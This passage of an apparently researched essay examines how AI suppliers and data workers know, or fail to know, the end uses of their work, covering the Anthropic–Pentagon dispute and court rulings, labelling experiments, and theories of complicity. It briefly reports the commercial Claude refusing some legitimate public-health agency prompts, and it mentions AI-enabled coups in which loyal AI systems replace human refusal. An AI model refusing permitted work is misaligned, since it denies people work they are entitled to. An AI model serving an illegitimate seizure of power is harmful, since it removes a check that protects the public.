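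Rights groups think Microsoft should have acted much earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argues that years of reporting on Israeli surveillance had given the company ample reason to check this customer more closely. Even if Microsoft could not read the files, it knew that the customer was a military intelligence unit and wanted a separate area for a huge volume of data, which was enough to justify asking what the data were. Whether Microsoft would be legally liable for the customer's acts is a separate question.

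Microsoft reviews some uses in advance. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" between July 2025 and June 2026, but the count does not show how often a review changes a sale.

As far as outsiders can tell, cutting off the service did not end the surveillance. The data appeared to leave the country soon after The Guardian's report, and the newspaper's sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft can no longer learn about this use from its billing records, as it once might have.

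### Anthropic, Palantir and the raid in Venezuela

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, not only to prepare for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Albergotti reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but thinks it played no meaningful role in the capture. The Pentagon accessed Claude mainly through Palantir, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (Mathews, 2026).

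Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. A senior administration official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*) that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid. The official said the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot. In Albergotti's account, the subject came up during a regular check-in between the two companies, and the Palantir executive was alarmed enough to report the conversation to the Pentagon.

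Anthropic denied this, saying that it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon, or with any partner outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The two accounts may describe the same conversation, since a technical question about how Claude had performed could sound like an objection to someone expecting one. The district court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive's concern was about Claude's abilities, the morality of the raid or something else. The Pentagon did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the government acted against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

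Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts or risk scores. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in all cases, and a spokesperson said that it worked closely with partners to ensure compliance. That confidence must have come mainly from what the Pentagon and its partners told it. The officials' account that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in a raid, if true, also suggests that the company had limited visibility, because an executive who could look this up would not have needed to ask.

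Sometimes a supplier learns of a use because a customer asks permission. Albergotti recounts that by September 2025, Anthropic had turned down contractors for federal law enforcement agencies who wanted to use its tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Those contractors had read the policy and asked about it, but Anthropic would have found it much harder to detect such use by a contractor that did not ask.

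### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for some time. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all the restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses", which would extend to the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors.

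On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that "any lawful use" wording go into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Such a clause gives a supplier little contractual reason to ask about the end use, since any lawful answer would be acceptable. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the wording, or the Pentagon would either blacklist it or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel firms to supply goods for national defence.

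Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael listed among the reasons that the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. That questioning may have been an attempt to learn about an end use.

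### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon's case is stronger than the insults that came with it suggest. Its first argument is about authority. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the military, but the public doesn't elect the board of an AI company. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reproduces a post by Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, which said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". On this argument, if the law on autonomous weapons or surveillance is too weak, Congress should change it.

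The official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic's two categories had considerable grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. A company that cannot see an operation is badly placed to judge a case in a grey area, because it lacks the commander's intelligence, legal advice and knowledge of alternatives. Secrecy may prevent the commander from sharing them.

Reliability also matters, and the appeals court gave it the most weight. Commanders need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a prohibition. Because Claude reaches the military through other firms' software, the limit could cause problems well beyond Anthropic's own contract. Military planners told Albergotti they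 feared building an operation around a company such as Palantir and losing the use of its product halfway through.

This can happen without a remote switch, because a model can refuse a task as a result of how its developer trained it. In a mild example from 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. During a raid, there might be no time for a fix. Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

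Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews that rivals such as China, Russia and Iran will build these weapons whatever US companies decide, so the Pentagon should have "wide license". Karp favours limits on domestic agencies and said the Pentagon had no plans to use the products on Americans. Palantir has an interest in that answer because it sells to the Pentagon, but it has also thought about the question and chosen the opposite policy from Anthropic's.

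Anthropic's reply rests partly on knowledge that a customer lacks. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company based its limits on its understanding of how its models fail. Albergotti compares this with a fighter jet, whose maker warns pilots that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force but does not demand a guarantee that nobody will exceed it. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where a warning and a test report might address much of the concern. It works less well for surveillance, because Anthropic also objected that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and a warning about reliability would not address that objection.

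The technical evidence also weakens the fear of a shutdown in the middle of an operation. Claude Gov does not change once deployed, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Some risk remains, as with any language model, because tests can miss refusals that occur only in rare situations. All of this gives the Pentagon a reasonable case for buying from another supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift many of their ordinary safeguards for military users, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The courts had to decide whether the same reasons also justified treating Anthropic as a security threat.

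### Two laws, two rulings

The government had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The California district court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

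In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The first law, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticism and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models, and was arguing instead that it did not trust the company. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

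On 25 September the Washington court ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a wider definition. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

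Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the underlying concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority also accepted a "clean break" as an alternative to the delay, expense and uncertainty of investigating every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

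Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" requires deliberate deception because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and that an openly stated contractual limit is not deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. She seems to have the better argument about incentives, whatever the right reading of the statute. A supplier that writes its limits into a contract and asks whether the customer keeps to them now faces more risk than one that never asks. However, the raid was only one of the Pentagon's stated reasons, and the majority's free speech ruling rested on the refused contract term, so the decision does not establish that questioning an integrator is enough by itself to justify exclusion.

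Even an exclusion would not have let Anthropic know where its model ends up. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing on the case, reports that government lawyers said a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system despite the section 3252 designation. The finished system would not contain Claude. Anthropic might see only a request for help with code that gave no sign of what it would control.

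Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open that month, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

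## What does secrecy protect, and what changes when contributors are told?

Clients and vendors have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A training method can be very valuable to a competitor, a medical image can identify a patient, and a list of places an army photographs could help its enemy hide. But these reasons apply to different information, and few require hiding the end use from the people who help build the system.

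### What clients and vendors want to protect

AI companies worry about theft by competitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) recounts a July Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. The company reportedly sped this up after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January, allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's employees can see only the projects they have clearance for, a practice called "information tenting". Staff working on o1, a model then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach.

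The people inside such a tent still know which model they are making. OpenAI hides the project from other employees and outsiders, but it doesn't need to hide it from the engineers working on it.

Data vendors are a bigger risk, because one vendor often works for several rival labs. The start-up Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM, a free software library in which a hacking group had planted malicious code. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, a figure Mercor had not confirmed. Meta paused its projects with Mercor indefinitely, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.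 According to The Next Web (2026), the labs were alarmed because the breach may have exposed their criteria for selecting data, their labelling rules and their training strategies, which are harder for a competitor to copy than a dataset.

Mercor told the contractors on Meta's projects very little. AI News' *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026), a repost of a Wired story, reports that the contractors could no longer log hours and that a project lead said only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope".

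The labs were right to fear a leak, but this one came through software rather than a contractor. The labs also feared exposing their methods, but labellers have to see part of those methods to do their work. If labellers already have the instructions, withholding the end use protects the less valuable of the two secrets, unless the end use would reveal an unannounced product.

Secrecy can also protect workers, mainly when it covers their identities. Mercor faces at least seven class actions over a data breach that exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). A leaked file that linked names to military projects could be much more dangerous. Somali transcribers such as Ismail might have faced reprisals if people around them had learned that Appen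 supplied the US Air Force. Workers who don't know who the client is can't reveal it, but an armed group might not believe that they don't know. They also can't decide whether the pay is worth the danger.

The people who appear in the data need protection too, and this is the best argument for cutting tasks into fragments. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) describes systems that give each worker only a few letters of a word, so that nobody reads the whole text. Small pieces can be dangerous in combination, since a ZIP code, a gender and a date of birth together identify 87 per cent of people in the United States. *CrowdMask*, by Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, has crowd workers filter out private information in stages. These designs hide the patient or the card-holder, and a client could use them while still telling workers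 that the scans come from a hospital.

Military clients have the most serious reasons for secrecy. Labelling instructions can reveal how much a sensor can detect, which objects interest analysts and what the software still gets wrong. A platform open to anonymous workers around the world would be an obvious place for a foreign intelligence service to look. For similar reasons, the US government did not tell most of its wartime workers at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge about the atomic bomb. A platform could still name the military as the client and keep locations and capabilities secret, although even the name might tell an opponent which tasks to study.

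Secrecy also has drawbacks for the Pentagon. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that only 27 per cent of the AI professionals it surveyed had ever worked directly on a Pentagon-funded project. It argues that the mystery around many of these projects leads professionals to question the Pentagon's motives, and some assume the work means "autonomous killer drones".

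Finally, a client may want labels from people who have no opinion about it, because someone who disapproves of the client might work carelessly or sabotage the data. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) offers some evidence that attitudes affect labels. It studied US-based annotators who checked AI-generated labels in tables of emissions, a task with right and wrong answers. Those who liked AI less were more accurate overall because they let fewer of its errors through. A less favorable attitude improved the work in this case, but the attitude was toward AI rather than a client, and more than half of the annotators had not answered the survey about it.

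### The tumour-cell experiment

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested how a stated purpose affects ordinary labelling work. They hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, without telling them it was an experiment. All the workers had the same job, which was to click the centre of each of 90 cells in an image. They first had to watch a three-minute training video and pass a quiz, both unpaid. They then earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

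Chandler and Kapelner divided the workers at random into three groups. They thanked the first group for its help and explained that cancer researchers had more images than they could label. They told the second group only to find "objects of interest". They gave the third group the same instructions but warned that nobody would keep its labels.

| What the researchers said | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked to within two pixels | Average hourly pay |
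|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels will help find tumour cells | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| Nothing about the purpose, and the labels will be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

Hearing the purpose made people more likely to start labelling and to continue. After adjusting for country, Chandler and Kapelner estimate that it raised the share who labelled anything by 4.6 percentage points and the share who labelled at least five images by 8.5 points, an increase of almost a quarter. It had no clear effect on accuracy, and the difference in hourly pay could be due to chance. The warning that the labels would be discarded lowered accuracy by about 7 points but did not clearly change how many images people labelled.

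Only the first group was thanked, which may account for some of the benefit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of purpose. At least one worker in the second group guessed that the objects were cells, and guesses like that would make the measured effect too small. The result fits earlier laboratory work. *Man's search for meaning*, by Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, found that people building Lego models or searching for pairs of letters wanted more pay to continue when their work had less point.

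Nearly everyone approves of cancer research, so a client with a purpose like that has a commercial reason to mention it. The experiment can't show how many workers would leave if they learned of a purpose they disliked, or whether such workers would become careless.

### Tasks that look harmful

The nearest evidence on unwelcome purposes comes from computer security. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar tested whether a criminal could hire crowd workers to steal information from somebody else's task. They recruited 1,140 people on Mechanical Turk. The first task paid 5 cents and sent workers to a second task, posted under another name, where they had to type out the text in an image. In one version, workers also had to report that text to the requester of the first task.

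The share of workers who reported the details was 62.1 per cent when the image was an obviously fake credit card in the name of "Card Holder" and 32.8 per cent when it was a photograph of a card that looked real.

Other workers were told to enter an answer that the first requester had chosen. Three-quarters of them agreed to type "sun" for a scrawl that could have been "sun", "fun" or "gun", about the same as the 73.8 per cent who completed a plain version with no such instruction. Significantly fewer took part when the image clearly read "length". Of those who saw that image, only 28 per cent typed "sun", and the rest entered the right word. So some workers accepted the job but ignored the instruction they thought was wrong. A client with an unpopular purpose might reasonably fear that contributors who knew about it would do the same.

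*The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), by the same researchers, again found that roughly a third of workers would hand over potentially sensitive information, and that paying more doubled that share.

These workers could see the harm in the task itself, which a labeller drawing boxes around pedestrians usually can't. They also appeared to be helping with a crime against a card-holder, which is quite different from working on a lawful military contract. Lasecki and colleagues did not establish why people declined, and some may have feared losing their accounts. Still, about half of the people who would do a harmless-looking version of the task did not do the harmful-looking one, a much larger effect than the tumour-cell experiment found.

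### What professionals say they would do

Better-paid AI workers have been asked directly about military work. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry for CSET. The title quotes one respondent's best reason for taking Pentagon work and another's for refusing it. About 38 per cent felt positive about such work and nearly 40 per cent were neutral, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), so less than a quarter felt negative.

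CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares this survey with a second one and concludes that most respondents in both were comfortable working on Pentagon projects, but their views varied with the end use. People like these would need to know more than the client's name to decide whether to contribute.

A newer survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the effect of disclosure. It asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States where they had applied for jobs and what would worry them about an employer. When a respondent's answers conflicted, for example because they objected to military work but had applied to Amazon, the survey showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked whether this changed their mind.

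Only 55 per cent of these applicants said that they were now less likely to apply. Between 50 and 83 per cent, depending on the issue, already had some awareness of the conduct. Some said that the company would hire somebody else. Among those whose minds had not changed, about a fifth said that the salary and prestige mattered more, a similar share wanted to know more about their specific role, and a similar share thought that such companies were impossible to avoid or gave another moral justification. A company's cloud services for the military would not have stopped one respondent from applying, but the respondent would have considered them before accepting a job.

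Among the 90 respondents who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 per cent had no concern about military use of their work, and 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents guessed that only 17 per cent of people in the field shared that concern. The sample is too small and self-selected to show what the field thinks, but underestimates like this would discourage people from being the first to object. Confidentiality agreements probably make the problem worse for data workers.

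Developers who already have jobs seem even more willing to go along. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley about their ethics and pressure from their superiors. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of the 421 respondents would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool that surveils citizens. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The reported figures don't separate people who learned of the impact too late from those who knew and went ahead.

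Engineers who object often find they can do little about it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected ethical concerns from 115 software engineers who had volunteered for a survey on the subject, and interviewed 21 of them. Military use was the most common concern, raised by 17 people, five of whom had worked on navigation for autonomous drones. Worries about money and immigration status limited what the engineers felt able to do. One engineer at a payday lender thought raising the real problem would amount to asking the founders to close the company.

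The same interviews show how an engineer can work out a hidden use. One had to improve some telecoms software and came to suspect, from what the device did and the name of its main customer, that it was used for government surveillance. A crowd worker who sees one cropped image at a time has no comparable clues.

### Google's engineers and the crowd workers

Most Google employees did not learn about Project Maven through official disclosure. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account published by the AI Now Institute. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill. Reports in Gizmodo and The Intercept in March 2018 spread the news further.

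Thousands of Google employees signed a letter demanding that management adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", as quoted in In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Dozens resigned, according to Gizmodo, and Google decided not to renew a contract that its executives had hoped could lead to as much as $346 million in Pentagon work.

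Figure Eight's crowd workers could not join the protest, because they did not know that they had labelled images for the same project.

The two groups differed in almost everything besides what they knew, so comparing them doesn't show that knowledge made the difference. Google's engineers were well paid and hard to replace, and they had internal forums where they could organise. Workers on platforms like Figure Eight could earn as little as $1 an hour. If Figure Eight had told them everything, Google might still have ignored them, and some might have been glad to help the US military. The protest also coincided with public criticism, so nobody can say how much of Google's decision was due to its staff. Project Maven continued without Google. A proper test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would tell a random half of the labellers on a real project that the client was an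 army and count how many stopped.

At Clarifai, a smaller AI company, engineers worked behind papered-over windows in an office nicknamed "The Chamber of Secrets", and the chief executive assured them that they were saving lives. University of Colorado Boulder's *Unethical Engineering* (2022) recounts that Liz O'Sullivan and her colleagues worked out from project documents that the client was the Department of Defense. When they confronted the chief executive, he said that the software would probably end up in autonomous weapons, and O'Sullivan quit the next day. Professional staff can also be kept from knowing the end use of their work, but Clarifai's engineers had documents to read and a boss to question, while Ismail had neither at Appen.

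Contributors who learn how their work is used have also achieved less since 2018. Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer who worked on Azure, says he had not realised the service was supporting Israeli military operations in Gaza. He helped to found a protest group and organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus in October 2024, and says the company dismissed him by phone the next day. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, argues that successful protests have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel in response to staff pressure. Abdalla's search of US newspapers found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers, peaking in the late 2010s. The number could have fallen since then partly because editors lost interest.

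### Refusal as a check on power

Whether contributors know the end use also matters to people who will never work in AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decisions, and that a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. They fear that AI systems loyal to one leader or a small group could do this work instead, so that human refusal would no longer be an obstacle.

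Anthropic makes the same argument in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

The argument also applies to the people who build AI systems. A soldier who faces a crowd knows what the order means, but the Toloka workers who labelled street clips from Moscow did not know what their answers were for. A client who hides the purpose therefore gets help from people who might have refused, without having to persuade, threaten or replace them.

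But refusal is a strong check only if the people who refuse are hard to replace, and most data workers are not. At the completion rates in the credit card experiment, a client would have to approach roughly 1,600 workers to get 1,000 completed tasks with the fake card, and roughly 3,000 with the realistic one. A government or a large company could easily bear the delay and extra expense, and could also offer more than the experiment's 5 cents. Platforms may already have workers in reserve, as Mindrift's very wide recruitment suggests.

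Individual workers also have less freedom to refuse than the rules imply. Mechanical Turk's terms say that workers may choose their tasks, but *Taking A HIT* (2016) points out that requesters may reject finished work without paying and that workers have little recourse. A worker who discovers the purpose halfway through a task and quits loses the time already spent, and one who has waited months for a first assignment may not feel able to turn it down. A refugee in Kakuma has a far stronger claim to financial need than the computer science graduates in North America who plead it.

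Workers who are hard to replace have more power, whatever their pay. Appen, for example, had trouble finding Somali speakers. If even a few dozen transcribers had refused to work for the US Air Force, the project might have stalled. The doctors and lawyers who work for Mercor might have similar power over a project that needed their expertise.

Refusal can also block things that most voters want. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values and ideological orientations diverge significantly from those of the general public. A veto held by engineers is therefore a poor substitute for one held by voters, and the Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Disclosure would also sort people by their views. Some students in the 2026 survey said they would be honoured to do military work, and if clients disclosed their purposes, people like them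 would take the jobs that others declined. A project could then continue with nobody inside it likely to object.

A contributor who can't stop a project can still warn people about it. Refusal works only if many people join in, but a single person with evidence can alert a journalist, a regulator or a court. Leaks to the press made up 22 per cent of the actions in Abdalla's newspaper search, tied with petitions and other quiet internal protests as the most common kind. Clients with legitimate secrets fear such leaks, because workers can expose a lawful operation through the same channel as an abuse. Of the ways contributors can check a project, warning others depends least on their being hard to replace. A Figure Eight labeller who quit in October 2017 would have achieved little, but one who knew the client and the purpose could have told a reporter about Project Maven five months before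 the story broke.

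## Is a contributor to blame for a use they did not know about?

Whether ignorance excuses a contributor depends on why they did not know and what they could have done about it. Figure Eight's labellers could not have warned anybody about Project Maven because they did not know about it, so it would be unfair to blame them for keeping quiet. That reasoning does not cover an engineer who guesses the purpose and decides not to check, or a firm that knows the client and keeps the name from its workers.

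### From "no one did it alone" to "no one is responsible"

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the many hands problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980), which concerns government decisions. People usually respond to the problem by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the meaning of responsibility, and argues in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that individual officials are responsible more often than either response suggests. One official can also be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

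People can be responsible for something that none of them did alone. One argument against this is that each person supplied only a part, and somebody else would have stepped in if any of them had refused, so no one made the difference and no one is to blame. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, shows why this argument fails. A labeller who says "someone else would have done it" is pointing to a replacement who would then have been responsible. But the replacement could say the same thing, and so could the next one. If the excuse works for one person, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did.

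Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no other action been sufficient. A labeller can meet this test even if the platform has thousands of other workers who could do the same job. The labeller is then one cause among many, but is to blame only if they also acted without compulsion and without ignorance, though Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. For example, an oil company executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a procedure is not excused if they should have known such lapses were likely, perhaps because the team had strong incentives to hurry.

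Blame is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but somebody failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it may be hopeless to ask which of 500 transcribers caused a wrongful arrest, but somebody decided not to tell the transcribers the client's name.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and returned to it with three colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). She found many hands at four levels. A company may have no one responsible for all the decisions about a product. Within the company, separate groups of engineers write separate modules. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware, which can also fail. Nissenbaum held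 that people are to blame for harm when their own faulty actions caused it, but many hands make it hard to see whose actions those were. She worried that nobody would step forward to answer for the harm, whether because they were honestly puzzled or because they preferred not to. That would not mean that nobody was at fault. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused machine-learning components as a difficult but solvable technical problem.

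The classic case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate and nobody properly followed up the accident reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. That does not mean no one was responsible, because many of those involved could have acted differently.

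Thompson concedes that even after everyone has accepted their share of the blame, the harm can still seem greater than all the individual faults combined. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick" and think they arise mainly from the method people use to assign responsibility. Whichever view is right, a gap between the harm and the individual faults is no reason to avoid assessing each person's share of the blame.

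### When not knowing is a fault

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance would normally excuse him, but perhaps there was a sign above the button and he did not bother to read it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls a failure like this a "benighting act", something a person does or fails to do that leaves them ignorant later. In an AI company, a contributor's benighting act might be not opening a client's briefing.

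Gideon Rosen and others argue from this idea that blame for an act done in ignorance must trace back to someone consciously doing what they thought was wrong, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia. If John is to blame for the fall only because he is to blame for his ignorance, we have to ask whether he is to blame for ignoring the sign. On their view he is, but only if he believed at the time that he ought to read it, or was to blame for not believing so. The same question then arises about that earlier failure.

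People seldom do wrong knowingly, according to two other defenders of the argument, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy. Rosen argues that we can rarely be sure someone has, because a person who knowingly does wrong looks much like one who has talked themselves into thinking it is all right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that all three would have us revise most of our ordinary judgements of blame. Judgements that blame contributors who did not know the end use would be among the first we gave up.

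Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some say that a belief can count even when the person is not thinking about it. A woman drinking her third gin may know that she shouldn't, even if the thought does not occur to her as she lifts the glass. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that Rosen's side defines control too narrowly, and proposes that what matters is whether the person had the capacity to become aware. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes another view, that ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern, whether or not the person realised that they ought to find out more.

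The critics are more convincing about supply chains. On Rosen's view, people could avoid blame by never thinking about whether their work was wrong, and a company could protect its staff from blame by teaching them not to think about it. People who are good at rationalising also seem to be the easiest to excuse on this view.

Alexander Guerrero offers a principle that fits contributors more closely. It holds that someone who knows that they do not know whether an animal has significant moral status is to blame if they eat it anyway. Many contributors likewise know that they do not know the end use. But without a further condition, such as a particular reason to suspect serious harm, almost every data worker would be to blame under this principle, even those given innocuous tasks. Philosophers also disagree about how specific a suspicion must be. Some require the person to have foreseen the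 kind of harm that occurred, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt.

### Helping with somebody else's wrong

A contributor rarely commits the final wrong but helps an army or a police force commit it, so the question is whether the contributor is complicit.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where a single crew added almost nothing to the destruction. Kutz holds each crew member accountable because they meant to do their part, even if they hated the mission. A transcriber who believes they are helping to build a speech recogniser intends to take part only in that. If the client uses it to tap phones, the transcriber's accountability depends largely on whether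 we describe the shared project as "working for the client", which everybody joined, or as "tapping phones", which most did not.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a person can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. Knowingly contributing to the wrong can be enough, and so can contributing when one should have known. They discuss aid agencies that fed refugees after the Rwandan genocide. The agencies knew that some of the food would go to the killers who controlled the camps, though they wanted no part in the killers' plans.

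Lepora and Goodin treat blame as a matter of degree. They multiply the badness of the wrong by the importance of the contribution and by the contributor's responsibility for making it, which depends on how freely they acted and what they knew. They then add something for any purpose the contributor shared with the wrongdoer, also scaled by responsibility. Nobody could put real numbers into this formula, but it implies that a contributor who did not know about the use, and could not reasonably have known, has no responsibility and therefore no blame, however terrible the use.

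Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's agree about a transcriber who doesn't know the use, but they can differ about a vendor that knows and doesn't care. On Kutz's account, the vendor might argue that it never joined the phone-tapping project because it only wanted to sell data. Lepora and Goodin would readily call it complicit.

### Always the next person along

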